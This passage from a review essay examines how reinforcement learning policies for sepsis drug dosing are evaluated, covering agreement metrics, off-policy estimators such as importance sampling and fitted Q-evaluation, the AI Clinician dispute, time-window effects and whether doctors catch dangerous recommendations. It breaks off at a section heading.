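- **Dose difference** is the average gap between the recommended and the actual amount.

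These measures can rank the same disagreements differently. The next table uses the vasopressor levels from Jia and colleagues' grid and treats the policy's dose as the median of the level it selects. Doses are in µg/kg/min.

| Doctor gives | Policy recommends | Exact match | Within one level | Dose difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (level 0) | 0.135 (level 2) | no | no | 0.135 |
| 0.27 (level 3) | 0.786 (level 4) | no | yes | 0.516 |
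| 0.46 (level 4) | 0.786 (level 4) | yes | yes | 0.326 |

The smallest gap in dose is the only one that fails both matching tests.

A policy can also score well on agreement with clinicians while withholding a drug that patients need. Doctors in Jia and colleagues' test data gave vasopressors only 15% of the time, so a policy that never gave them would match the doctors on that drug 85% of the time. Distance scores have a similar weakness. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, divide each difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's by the largest recorded dose of the drug, then subtract the average from 1. If the largest recorded vasopressor dose were 1.0 and a patient in shock needed 0.1, a policy that withheld the drug would still score 0.9.

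Measures of agreement with clinicians can conflict, as they do in Wanjari's results. His penalty on unfamiliar decisions lowered exact match and more than doubled the average gap in fluid between the policy and the doctors, from 0.020 to 0.046 on his scale. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.0057 to 0.0052, so by that measure the policy moved slightly closer to the doctors.

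Retraining alone can also change many recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Comparing a single training run with a constraint to a single run without one therefore can't show which recommendations the constraint changed.

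### Why perfect agreement would be a bad result

A policy that always agreed with doctors would add nothing to their judgement and would repeat their mistakes. It could also take a decision that was right for one patient and repeat it in a patient for whom it is wrong. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of vasopressors, which doctors stop when a patient recovers but also when the patient moves to comfort care. The records have no label distinguishing the two, so a policy that learned from both could recommend withdrawing the drug from a patient doctors are still trying to save.

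This is a reason to be careful with the higher agreement Wanjari found near the end of stays. He treats it as a sign of safety, reasoning that doctors' last decisions either prepared a survivor for discharge or responded to a crisis. But some of the last decisions before a death may have been decisions to let the patient die, and agreeing with those doesn't show that a policy is safe.

Very low agreement with clinicians is no better, because a policy that never did what doctors did would recommend treatments supported by few similar cases and discard what the doctors had seen at the bedside. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to physicians' practice and to use learning programs to find which of the doctors' own decisions worked best.

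### How a high score can hide the hazardous cases

A policy that obeys the safety rules must disagree with doctors whenever they break those rules. In 2.2% of decisions, doctors took one of the four actions that Festor and colleagues defined as dangerous, so a policy that obeyed the rules and otherwise copied the doctors would agree with them 97.8% of the time. The highest possible agreement is often much lower in situations where a rule applies.

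| Scenario | Highest possible agreement where the patient is at risk | Overall agreement lost by correcting every case |
|---|---|---|
| A: low pressure left untreated | 46% | 1.6 points |
| B: too much vasopressor | 97.5% | 0.3 points |
| C: too little fluid | 46% | 0.04 points |
| D: fluid overload | 62.6% | 0.4 points |

In scenario D, a safe policy must disagree with 37.4% of the doctors' decisions. But correcting all 3,517 overload doses would lower overall agreement by less than half a percentage point, a drop few readers would notice in a table of results.

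A much worse policy could also agree with doctors 97.8% of the time. One policy might disagree only when the doctor's dose was hazardous, while another might copy every hazardous dose and disagree in the same number of harmless cases, perhaps over whether to give 150 or 200 mL of fluid.

In practice, policies agree with doctors far less often than this ceiling allows. Wanjari's policy matched doctors exactly in 64% to 69% of decisions, so the four rules could account for only a small part of the disagreement. The rest comes from the policy's other dosing choices, and much of it may involve the sickest patients. Liang and colleagues expect lower agreement for these patients because the policy has more room to differ from standard treatment.

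A more useful report would split the decisions at risk by whether the doctor's dose was hazardous. The policy should disagree with hazardous doses, except in cases such as brain haemorrhage, but frequent disagreement with doses that avoided the hazard would need an explanation. Researchers could report agreement on all other decisions separately.

Recent before-and-after comparisons don't yet show how clinical safety rules affect agreement with clinicians. The constraint in Wanjari's study favours familiar doses. The classifier in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* does too, and it raised agreement in most comparisons. A rule against hazardous actions that doctors often take should lower agreement in the cases it covers. Liang and colleagues tested clinical rules, but they compared value and violations, not agreement.

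### Plots of mortality against dose difference

Many sepsis studies use agreement with doctors as evidence of benefit. They subtract the dose the doctor gave from the dose the policy recommends and plot mortality against the difference. The curve is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses match. Jia and colleagues found this minimum at zero difference for both their original policy and their retrained one. They took this to imply that the original policy was effective and that the retrained one was valid. But the original policy often made the sudden dose jumps that Jia and colleagues considered dangerous, so a favourable plot doesn't show that a policy is safe.

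Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and a policy that never treats anyone. Both produced the U shape, and for vasopressors their curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's.

The pattern can arise even if the drug has no effect. Suppose 700 mildly ill patients get no vasopressor and 10% of them die, 200 sicker patients get 0.1 µg/kg/min and 25% die, and 100 very sick patients get 0.8 µg/kg/min and 50% die. For a policy that never gives the drug, mortality rises from 10% where the policy's dose matches the doctors' dose to 50% where the doses differ by 0.8 µg/kg/min. Mortality rises with the difference because doctors give more of the drug to sicker patients, so the plot is not evidence that withholding vasopressors saves lives.

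Other policies produce nearly the same curve because of the action grid. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the medians of all levels except the top one are close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation looks almost like no treatment. A constraint that moves a policy towards lower doses could therefore improve its plot without helping patients, because the policy would match the doctors more often in patients who were already less ill.

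The opposite can also happen. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies for sedatives and painkillers on 47,144 intensive care stays, one to reduce pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy died slightly more often (a correlation of 0.119), while those whose treatment was closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.316). Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference to how the policies handled patients with many other illnesses, and suggest that rewarding survival after discharge leads to safer treatment.

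That may be true, but the correlation could arise without any benefit. If a policy recommends ordinary doses for patients likely to live and unusual ones for patients likely to die, agreement will be higher among survivors whether or not the unusual doses would help.

Adjusting for severity makes such comparisons more informative. Liu and colleagues describe a study of the blood thinner heparin in which researchers examined how disagreement with the policy was associated with clotting and bleeding, adjusting for age, weight, SOFA score and earlier complications. Such adjustment can't account for factors missing from the records. As a simple check, every plot could also include curves for random treatment and no treatment. If the learned policy's curve looks the same as those, the plot is no evidence for the policy.

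### Offering doctors several doses

Measuring agreement against a single recommended dose assumes that one dose is clearly best. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, instead trained a policy to return a set of doses with nearly equal value, from which the doctor can choose. A dose a belongs to the set for state s if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

V*(s) is the value of the best treatment from state s, and ζ is the fraction of that value the designers will accept losing. If the best value is 60 and ζ is 5%, the set includes every dose with a value of at least 57.

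The Q-value here assumes that the doctor picks the worst dose on offer in every later window. Without that assumption, small losses could accumulate. If a doctor gave up 5% of the value in each of 13 windows, only 51% would remain. The worst-case assumption is meant to keep the loss over the whole stay within 5%.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 MIMIC-III patients. On a critical care physician's advice, they replaced the usual fluid levels with larger ones that reflect how doctors give fluid. The top level began at 2 litres. With ζ at 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable dose.

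Offering a set of doses instead of the single best one lowered the policy's estimated value, by an amount that depends on the estimation method. By one estimate, the value fell from 91.6 to 84.3, losing 39% of the policy's advantage over clinicians, who scored 73.1. By another, it fell from 92.2 to 89.7, losing 13%. Both estimates assume that the choice within a set is mostly random, so a doctor who used knowledge missing from the records might do better.

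Sets of this kind can reduce the benefit lost by following a safety rule. If a rule forbids one dose in the set but allows another, the policy can switch at an estimated loss of no more than about 5%. But healthier patients had more interchangeable doses than sicker ones. For a patient in severe shock, there may be no close substitute for a forbidden dose, and the loss could be much larger.

Near-equal value also doesn't make a dose safe. Tang and colleagues found that in some states, very high doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. They suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would have been similar either way. A doctor is unlikely to see the two options as interchangeable, and the high doses are dangerous for a patient with fluid overload. Designers would therefore need to remove forbidden doses from a set of near-equivalent options before showing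 it to anyone.

Some policies recommend a set of doses instead of a single dose. If such a policy counts as agreeing with a doctor whenever the dose given is in the set, offering more doses can raise its agreement rate, and a policy that offered all 25 would always agree. The agreement rate is therefore informative only alongside the average number of doses in the set.

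## Whether records can show that constraints reduce harm

A constraint reduces harm only if the policy recommends fewer dangerous doses, those doses do harm patients, doctors follow the policy, and no other part of the treatment gets worse. Hospital records can show that a policy recommends fewer dangerous doses. They give weaker evidence about whether those doses cause harm and whether other parts of the treatment would get worse, and no evidence about whether doctors would follow the policy. A small loss of estimated benefit and high agreement with clinicians don't show that a constraint protects patients.

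### From fewer violations to fewer deaths

| What has to be true | What hospital records can contribute |
|---|---|
| The policy recommends fewer dangerous doses | a direct count |
| Those doses cause harm | a comparison of outcomes, which confounding may distort |
| Doctors follow the policy | nothing, since no doctor in the records saw its advice |
| Nothing else gets worse | an estimate that depends on the evaluation method |

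Festor and colleagues counted how often doctors and two versions of the AI Clinician chose a hazardous dose, but did not assess what happened to the patients who received one. Records could help show whether the hazardous dose does harm in scenario D, where doctors gave it in more than a third of cases, so both choices are common enough to compare. But doctors may have given more fluid to patients who were getting worse, and the fluid trials didn't test this situation.

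*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that recommendations have an effect only if clinicians follow them. Experiments with doctors in simulated cases can test whether they do, but old records can't show this.

A policy that prevents dangerous doses can still fail to reduce deaths if its other changes to treatment do even slight harm, as a rough calculation shows. In every 1,000 decisions at which a patient was at risk, doctors chose a dangerous dose about 136 times and the retrained AI Clinician about 120 times. If doctors followed the policy half the time, and each dangerous dose raised the risk of death by 5 percentage points, the policy would prevent 8 dangerous doses and 0.4 deaths. But policies of this kind often differ from doctors in about a third of all decisions. If doctors also accepted 150 of those other changes, an average increase in risk of about 0.27 percentage points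 per change would cancel the whole gain, and a count of rule violations would miss this harm.

Restricting a policy's options can make it overuse the ones that remain. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that controlled only when to put patients on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its choices, the overuse disappeared. Banning one dose leaves many alternatives, so the effect should be milder, but the policy could still overuse whatever the rules allow.

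### Importance sampling and the shortage of matching patients

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the effect of all a policy's decisions together. The AI Clinician's team used weighted importance sampling, which averages the outcomes of past patients:

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Gᵢ is the outcome of patient i, and wᵢ is the patient's weight, calculated by multiplying the probability ratios for every window of the stay.

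Many learned policies recommend a single dose in each state. Such a policy assigns the recorded dose a probability of 1 if it matches the recommendation and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement during a stay removes the patient from the estimate. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients would remain if doctors matched the policy with the same probability in each window, independently of the other windows.

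| Chance of a match in each window | Patients left after 1 window | After 4 windows | After 13 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 656 | 254 |
| 70% | 700 | 240 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 63 | 0.1 |

At 70% agreement, slightly higher than Wanjari's policies achieved, the mortality estimate for all thousand patients is based on only ten of them, so one more death among those ten raises the estimate by ten percentage points.

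Real patient records give similar results. In a study by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 time windows, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate was based on people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

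The shortage is worse when researchers want to estimate a constraint's effect, because they have to compare two similar policies. The 25 matching patients had about 93 decisions in total. A constraint that altered 1% of recommendations would change about one of those decisions, far too few to estimate its effect on survival.

Importance sampling can also favour a policy because of which patients remain in the sample. In the same tests, the weighted method gave its highest estimate to a policy of never using either drug. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

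Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that neural networks estimated these probabilities poorly in sepsis data, and that a simpler method, looking up the most similar recorded cases, did better. Small errors multiply over a stay. If doctors give a certain dose 60% of the time but the model estimates 50%, a patient's weight in the evaluation is 1.2 times what it should be after one window, and almost 11 times what it should be after 13 windows with the same error.

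Many studies report an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that this measure is only an approximation and that researchers read too much into it. A very low number is still a good reason to distrust a result, but a high one is less informative because the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices may be wrong or the records may omit something important.

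### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need to match whole stays. Researchers train a network much as in Q-learning, but the target uses the dose that the policy under test would give next, π(s′), instead of the best one:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

Suppose that in the next state of the woman with pneumonia, the best dose is worth 60, but a rule forbids it, so the constrained policy gives a dose worth 50. With γ at 0.99, the target for her earlier dose is 49.5 instead of 59.4. Once the values converge, averaging them over patients' first windows gives the estimated value of the whole policy.

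Every recorded window contributes, so the results vary less than with importance sampling. But the network has little data for estimating the value of doses that doctors rarely gave, and its errors spread back to earlier windows, as they do during policy training. If the policy is trained and evaluated on the same records, the evaluation can repeat the policy's errors.

Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision, each patient contributes

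Q(s, π(s)) + w × (G − Q(s, π(s)))

If the doctor gave the policy's dose, the weight w is 1 divided by the doctors' probability of giving that dose. Otherwise, w is zero.

In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 20 received the policy's dose. Fourteen of the 20 survived, so their average outcome is 40 on the scale from −100 to +100, but the model predicted 60. Each of the 20 has a weight of 5, so the average correction over all 100 patients is 20 × 5 × (40 − 60) ÷ 100 = −20, which lowers the estimate from 60 to 40. If the model had predicted 40, the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The estimate is therefore right if either the model or the weights are right. Over a full stay, though, the weights multiply, so the correction again depends on very few patients.

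Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust method estimated that their learned policy would do better than the doctors. The method relied on a patient model that gave the policy an impossibly high value of about 70, when a value of about 50, with their discounting, meant that nobody died. The policy's apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

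The choice of method can therefore decide which policy looks best. *Position* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports that learned policies can do worse than random choices or simple imitation of doctors, comparisons that many studies leave out. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates a sepsis policy with both a simulator built from patient records and off-policy estimates, and treats agreement between them as stronger evidence than either alone. That is reasonable if their errors are independent, but if both rely on records that omit the same bedside sign, both may be wrong in the same way.

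None of these methods can correct for a factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome but isn't in the data. Doubly robust estimation protects only against an error in the model or the weights. Having more patients doesn't help either. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined clot-preventing treatment in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Standard fitted Q-evaluation showed a small improvement over doctors that was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding a reward during treatment made the estimated improvement larger and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. The study attributes the apparent improvement to confounding, but a hospital that looked only at the p-values could easily have concluded that the policy worked.

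### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In most of the AI Clinician's 500 training runs, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) asked how leaving patients with sepsis untreated could be better on average. They attributed the result to the way the AI Clinician's developers described patients and, above all, to importance sampling, which drops the sickest patients from a policy's estimate if the policy recommends something unusual for them. Their deaths then count against the doctors but not against the policy.

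Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system with one-hour windows and 5,366 patients, who had all received both drugs. They showed one patient for whom the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment for hours while MAP was below 65. They argued that the program never learned what vasopressors do to blood pressure because it was rewarded only for long-term survival.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues objected that a different model trained on a fraction of the patients couldn't show how theirs behaved. They also argued that one patient proved little, especially one whose doctors had tolerated a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias favored the AI Clinician's estimate, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They added that when a policy and a doctor disagree,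 little can be inferred about either, whichever was right.

The reply is convincing that the rebuilt system is weak evidence about the original, but it does much less to defend the estimated benefit. An estimator that can rank giving no treatment above the doctors' treatment isn't reliable for evaluating other policies. The point about disagreement also matters for safety constraints, because a constraint against a common hazard works by making the policy disagree with doctors. If little can be inferred from cases where they disagree, importance sampling can't show whether the constraint helped.

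Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness in their plot of mortality against dose difference. The plot used each patient's average difference, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy exactly. They published a new version that adds up the differences so that they no longer cancel. This corrects the error but doesn't account for sicker patients receiving more of both drugs.

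Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's patient model fitted the data. The team responded by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The results closely matched the records, although they were only averages. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.5 windows, against 14.4.

### Checking simulated patients against their medical notes

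In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions, and examined the distribution of simulated stay lengths. Even under the doctors' policy, the model ended too many stays early, which the average length had hidden because it matched the average for real stays.

Ji and colleagues traced the problem to how the AI Clinician's team prepared the data. The team cut off each record after 20 windows and then moved the patient straight to survival or death at 90 days. A patient who was still critically ill at the cut-off therefore appeared to leave intensive care then. The model learned from such cases that very sick patients might be discharged at any time. Doctors would normally stop a vasopressor and watch the patient before discharge, but in the model's simulations, the patient was still on one at the end of 52.8%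 of the stays that ended in survival, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

The researchers decided to run these checks after reviewing individual patients for whom the policy was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome surprisingly good. They had compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove it. The policy would have restarted treatment with 848 mL of fluid over four hours and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor.

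Only six patients in the woman's state had received that combination, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, a little fluid and no vasopressor, 148 survived. The policy ranked the first treatment higher. But if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, there would still be a 60% chance of all six patients surviving.

This recommendation breaks none of Festor's four hazard rules. The fluid comes to 212 mL an hour, below scenario D's limit of 240, and the vasopressor dose is a fifth of scenario B's limit. A policy constrained by these rules could have recommended the same treatment for the woman without recording a single violation.

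Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the dose recommended by Komorowski and colleagues' policy. These states covered about a quarter of the training data. On average, doctors had chosen the recommended dose 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. Their usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them. Komorowski and colleagues had argued that their policy avoids treatments that doctors almost never gave, but a minimum of five cases was evidently too low to ensure this.

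Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. In every simulation, the model predicted that he would survive with only limited fluid and vasopressor. Its description of him didn't include the tumour, so an evaluation based on this model would have credited the policy with saving him, even though neither fluid nor vasopressor could have done so.

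Reading notes in this way can expose dangers that a fixed list of rules misses. It can't measure how common those dangers are, because the researchers chose extreme cases. It also depends on simulated stays, so a policy learned without a patient model would need one before anyone could inspect it this way.

### A trial in virtual patients

The most direct test of an evaluation method is to use a policy and compare the results with the prediction. Researchers rarely do so. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records. Forty-five relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used simulated patients, and three included a prospective human trial:

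- Gao and colleagues (2023) tested controllers for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes.
- Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

Fourteen of the 50 studies have sepsis or septic shock in their titles, and all 14 used only retrospective evaluation.

Frost and colleagues examined the fixed time windows that 43 of the studies used. They started with 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin in MIMIC-IV. Staff typically raised the insulin about 14 minutes after a high blood sugar reading, so the reading and the response often fell within the same window. To avoid using information from after the decision, Frost and colleagues followed a recent recommendation and paired each window's dose with measurements from the previous window. When a high reading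 and the insulin increase it prompted fall in the same window, this pairing makes the reading look like a result of the increase. This reversal occurred in more than 70% of cases where a high reading prompted more insulin.

To test how dividing records into fixed time windows affects a learned policy, the researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They generated records by having a competent but imperfect policy treat virtual patients at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions divided into two-hour or four-hour windows, then tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients who were not in the training records.

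All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. On records divided into windows, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, though it was fairly accurate on the original records. A team that saw only the retrospective estimates might have started a human trial of a policy that made treatment worse.

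Much of this probably applies to sepsis. Four-hour windows are standard in sepsis research, which also uses two of the three algorithms, conservative and implicit Q-learning. Sepsis studies usually take the dose and the measurements from the same window. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so a drop in blood pressure, a dose increase and a recovery can all happen within one window. Jeter and colleagues warned in 2019 that such a window could make it look as if a patient with normal pressure had received a vasopressor, and that a program could learn to copy that treatment.

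Averaging can also hide hazards. If a patient's MAP is 50 for one hour and 75 for the other three, the four-hour average is about 69. Scenario A would not apply, and a policy that left the patient untreated during that hour would break no rule. Researchers can count violations directly, but only those that still appear in the data after it has been prepared.

The error in sepsis studies is unlikely to be the same size as in the diabetes trial. The simulator chose the time of each decision at random, while intensive care staff tend to act when a patient gets worse. Its policies also had only four measurements, compared with close to 50 in most sepsis studies. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the random timing and the small number of measurements may have made their policies more sensitive to the loss of information. The simulator gave rewards throughout treatment, whereas many sepsis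 policies receive one reward at the end, which could make evaluation even harder. The trial is good evidence that retrospective evaluation can miss a harmful policy, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens in sepsis.

### Shorter windows in sepsis records

Shorter windows would be a simple remedy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They used batch-constrained Q-learning throughout and converted doses between window lengths to test every policy on the same records. With a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, the clinicians scored 94.09.

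The table shows their main policies when tested on records with one-hour windows, for a test group of about 2,750 stays.

| Window used in training | Estimated value (95% confidence interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47–97.90) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12–97.98) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03–99.39) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60–96.42) | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. The four-hour policy has the highest estimate here, but that estimate is based on the fewest patients. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and only the two-hour policy's interval excludes the clinicians' value, by 0.03 points. The fitted Q-evaluation intervals are much narrower, but some don't contain the estimates they belong to. For example, the one-hour policy's estimate was 94.38, with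 an interval from 94.69 to 94.90.

Shorter windows describe treatment more accurately but make importance sampling harder, because a policy has more chances to differ from what the doctor did. When Sun and Tang tested the same group of policies on eight-hour windows, the effective sample size rose above 300. To keep it from collapsing, they had capped the largest weights and evaluated a blend that followed the doctors' pattern 10% of the time. The estimates therefore describe a policy somewhat closer to the doctors than the one a hospital would use.

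Four-hour windows can hide the brief episodes of low blood pressure that a safety rule should catch, but shortening the windows to one hour leaves too few matching patients to show whether the rule saves lives. Data from more hospitals would increase the number of patients but would not recover signs that nobody recorded.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock, JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou and colleagues took up the narrower question of when to start vasopressin, which doctors often add when norepinephrine isn't enough. They used records from MIMIC-IV, the multi-hospital eICU database, and hospital systems in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, divided into one-hour windows. A yes-or-no decision should be easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 doses, because the records include more patients for each option.

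In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy would start vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice. The study also reported a mortality benefit. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because this benefit is larger than expected from randomised trials, in which the relative risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). However, the guide also says the trials may have missed a benefit that depends on choosing the right patients and moment.

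Confounding is a plausible alternative explanation. A patient who needs only 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine is usually less ill than one who needs 0.37, so early vasopressin may be associated with survival even if the timing makes no difference. Using data from several hospitals makes the policy less likely to reflect one hospital's habits, but it doesn't remove this confounding, because doctors everywhere respond to how ill a patient looks.

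Randomisation can separate these explanations. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when a patient's dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something else. The trial tests whether starting earlier helps, but it doesn't test the OVISS policy, which sets the start time for each patient individually. Once a dosing policy was fit for use, researchers could test a safety constraint by randomly assigning hospitals to use the policy with or without it and comparing deaths and complications.

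## Whether doctors catch dangerous recommendations

Sepsis dosing policies would only advise doctors, so a dangerous recommendation harms a patient only if the doctor follows it. In experiments, intensive care doctors stopped most extreme doses, but these tests did not cover the subtler errors that a trained policy is likely to make.

### Training and the doctor as two barriers

In a talk in 2022, Festor described two barriers between a hazardous dose and the patient: the policy's training, which should keep it from recommending the dose, and the doctor, who can reject it. A barrier's integrity is the share of hazards it stops. Festor put the integrity of training at 0.881, while the doctor's was still unknown. If the doctor catches a share d of the dangerous recommendations that get past training, the share of hazards reaching the patient is

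(1 − 0.881) × (1 − d)

| Share the doctor catches | Hazards reaching the patient, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 119 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 1 |

The estimate of 0.881 for training may be too high. The retrained AI Clinician avoided the hazardous dose at 88.0% of at-risk decision points, which fits the definition of integrity. But its 18,929 dangerous choices are also 88.1% of the doctors' 21,489. If the estimate came from that ratio, it is the share of dangerous choices that remained, and training removed only 11.9% of them. A doctor who catches 90% would then let 88 in every 1,000 reach the patient instead of 12.

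Multiplying the two failure rates also assumes they are independent, meaning that doctors are as likely to catch the dangerous doses that get past training as any others. That is doubtful, because the policy learned from doctors and can share their mistakes. A doctor who habitually gives more fluid to overloaded patients won't object when the policy recommends it. Suppose doctors catch 95% of dangerous doses that look strange but only 45% of those that resemble common practice. Researchers who tested only strange doses might estimate that 6 hazards in 1,000 reach patients. If two thirds of the doses that get past training look familiar, the true number is 46 in 1,000.

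Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, also links the doctor's review to the policy's training. A doctor who has seen fifty good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one, so a better-trained policy could make doctors less likely to catch the dangerous recommendations it still makes.

The model also leaves out the doctor's own dangerous doses, about 136 in every 1,000 at-risk decisions. If doctors and the policy err independently, the policy would recommend a dangerous dose in about 103 cases where the doctor had planned a safe one. If doctors caught 80% of these recommendations, 21 patients would still get a dangerous dose. In another 120 cases, the policy would recommend a safe dose where the doctor had planned a dangerous one. Doctors would have to accept at least 17% of these corrections for the advice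 to reduce dangerous dosing overall. That seems achievable, but the policy would have fewer chances to correct doctors if both tend to make the same mistakes.

### Choosing a dose before seeing the advice

Most advisory systems show their recommendation at the start. In Jia and colleagues' 2021 workflow, the doctor records a dose before seeing the policy's, and so has to assess the patient without being influenced by it. The doctor can then compare the two doses.

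The dose recorded before the recommendation appears also lets researchers measure automation bias. If a doctor first enters 0.1 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, then sees a recommendation of 0.7 and prescribes 0.4, the advice moved the dose by 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, an influence of 0.5. Without the first entry, researchers couldn't tell whether the doctor would have prescribed 0.4 anyway.

Jia and colleagues would drop this step once an evaluation had built confidence in the policy. That would remove the safeguard when doctors trust the system most and may be less likely to check its recommendations.

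Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, write that doctors using any system of this kind must either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the advice adds little, or accept the advice blindly. Saying that the advice adds little seems too strong, since a second opinion can still help a doctor who has overlooked a falling blood pressure. But forming an independent opinion does take time. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns of a further problem, that doctors may be reduced to a "sense check" on the computer while remaining accountable for the outcome.

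### How advice and explanations change prescriptions

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), the Imperial College group behind the AI Clinician tested its influence on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer, drawn from 24 patients, and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple explanation showing which patient measurements had mattered most. The table gives the average absolute difference between the doses prescribed and those that doctors chose for the same patients without extra information.

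| Information shown | Difference in fluid (mL/hour) | Difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the differences in the two AI conditions were statistically significant. Absolute differences are positive even when doses vary only by chance, so the advice probably changed doses by less than these differences.

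The explanation had no clear additional effect. Doctors who rated it useful were no more likely to follow the advice, and several commented that the measurements it listed seemed physiologically implausible. This weakens the part of Jia and colleagues' safety argument that counts interpretability as a barrier. Their evidence for interpretability is a ranking of the measurements that most influence whether the policy gives a vasopressor. The ranking covers all patients together, so a doctor can't use it to learn why the policy recommended a particular dose for an individual patient.

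The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors. It did not test whether they would catch dangerous advice, because the researchers did not plant any. Detection can be very poor in other fields. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

### Deliberately unsafe advice in a simulated ward

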